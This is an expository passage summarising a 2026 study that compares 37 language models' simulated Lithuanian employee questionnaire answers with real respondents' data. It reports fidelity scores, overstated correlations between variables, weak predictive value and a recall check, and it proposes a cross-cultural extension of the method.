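*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) allows this check. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, profiles of 100 of these employees, listing facts such as age, education and role. The models then filled in the whole questionnaire in Lithuanian.

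The main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions, the consistency of answers within a scale, the differences between groups, and whether engagement links attitudes to performance as it does in people. The best model scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89 against the full sample. A statistical method that used no language model, and copied the distributions and correlations from the other 163 employees, scored 0.82.

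The models mostly got the direction of relationships right but made them too strong. The effect of attitudes on performance through engagement was 0.16 among people and 0.42 in the typical model. In the simulated answers, 67% of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were also too closely related to count as separate, compared with 33% among people. On four of seven other pathways where people showed no clear effect, the models' pooled answers did.

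These faults matter to anyone who wants to analyse simulated answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted regressions to simulated answers and used them to predict real employees' performance. On average, the predictions were worse than guessing the mean for every employee, though answers from four models worked about as well as real ones.

They also tested for recall by asking the models for the Lithuanian wording of the questions. No model reproduced more than 4.7% of the questions, and 22 models reproduced none. Models that recalled more didn't score higher. This makes it unlikely that memorised Lithuanian questions explain the scores, but the models may know the English versions, and the test didn't cover recall of people's answers.

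The study names the country and has human data from the same task, but only from Lithuania. To apply the method to cultural differences, a researcher would choose two attitudes that are closely linked in one country and barely linked in another, and check whether the simulated respondents show the same difference. The questions would have to measure the same attitudes in both countries. This test would be harder to pass by recall, because published reports include a country's averages far more often than correlations between individuals' answers.
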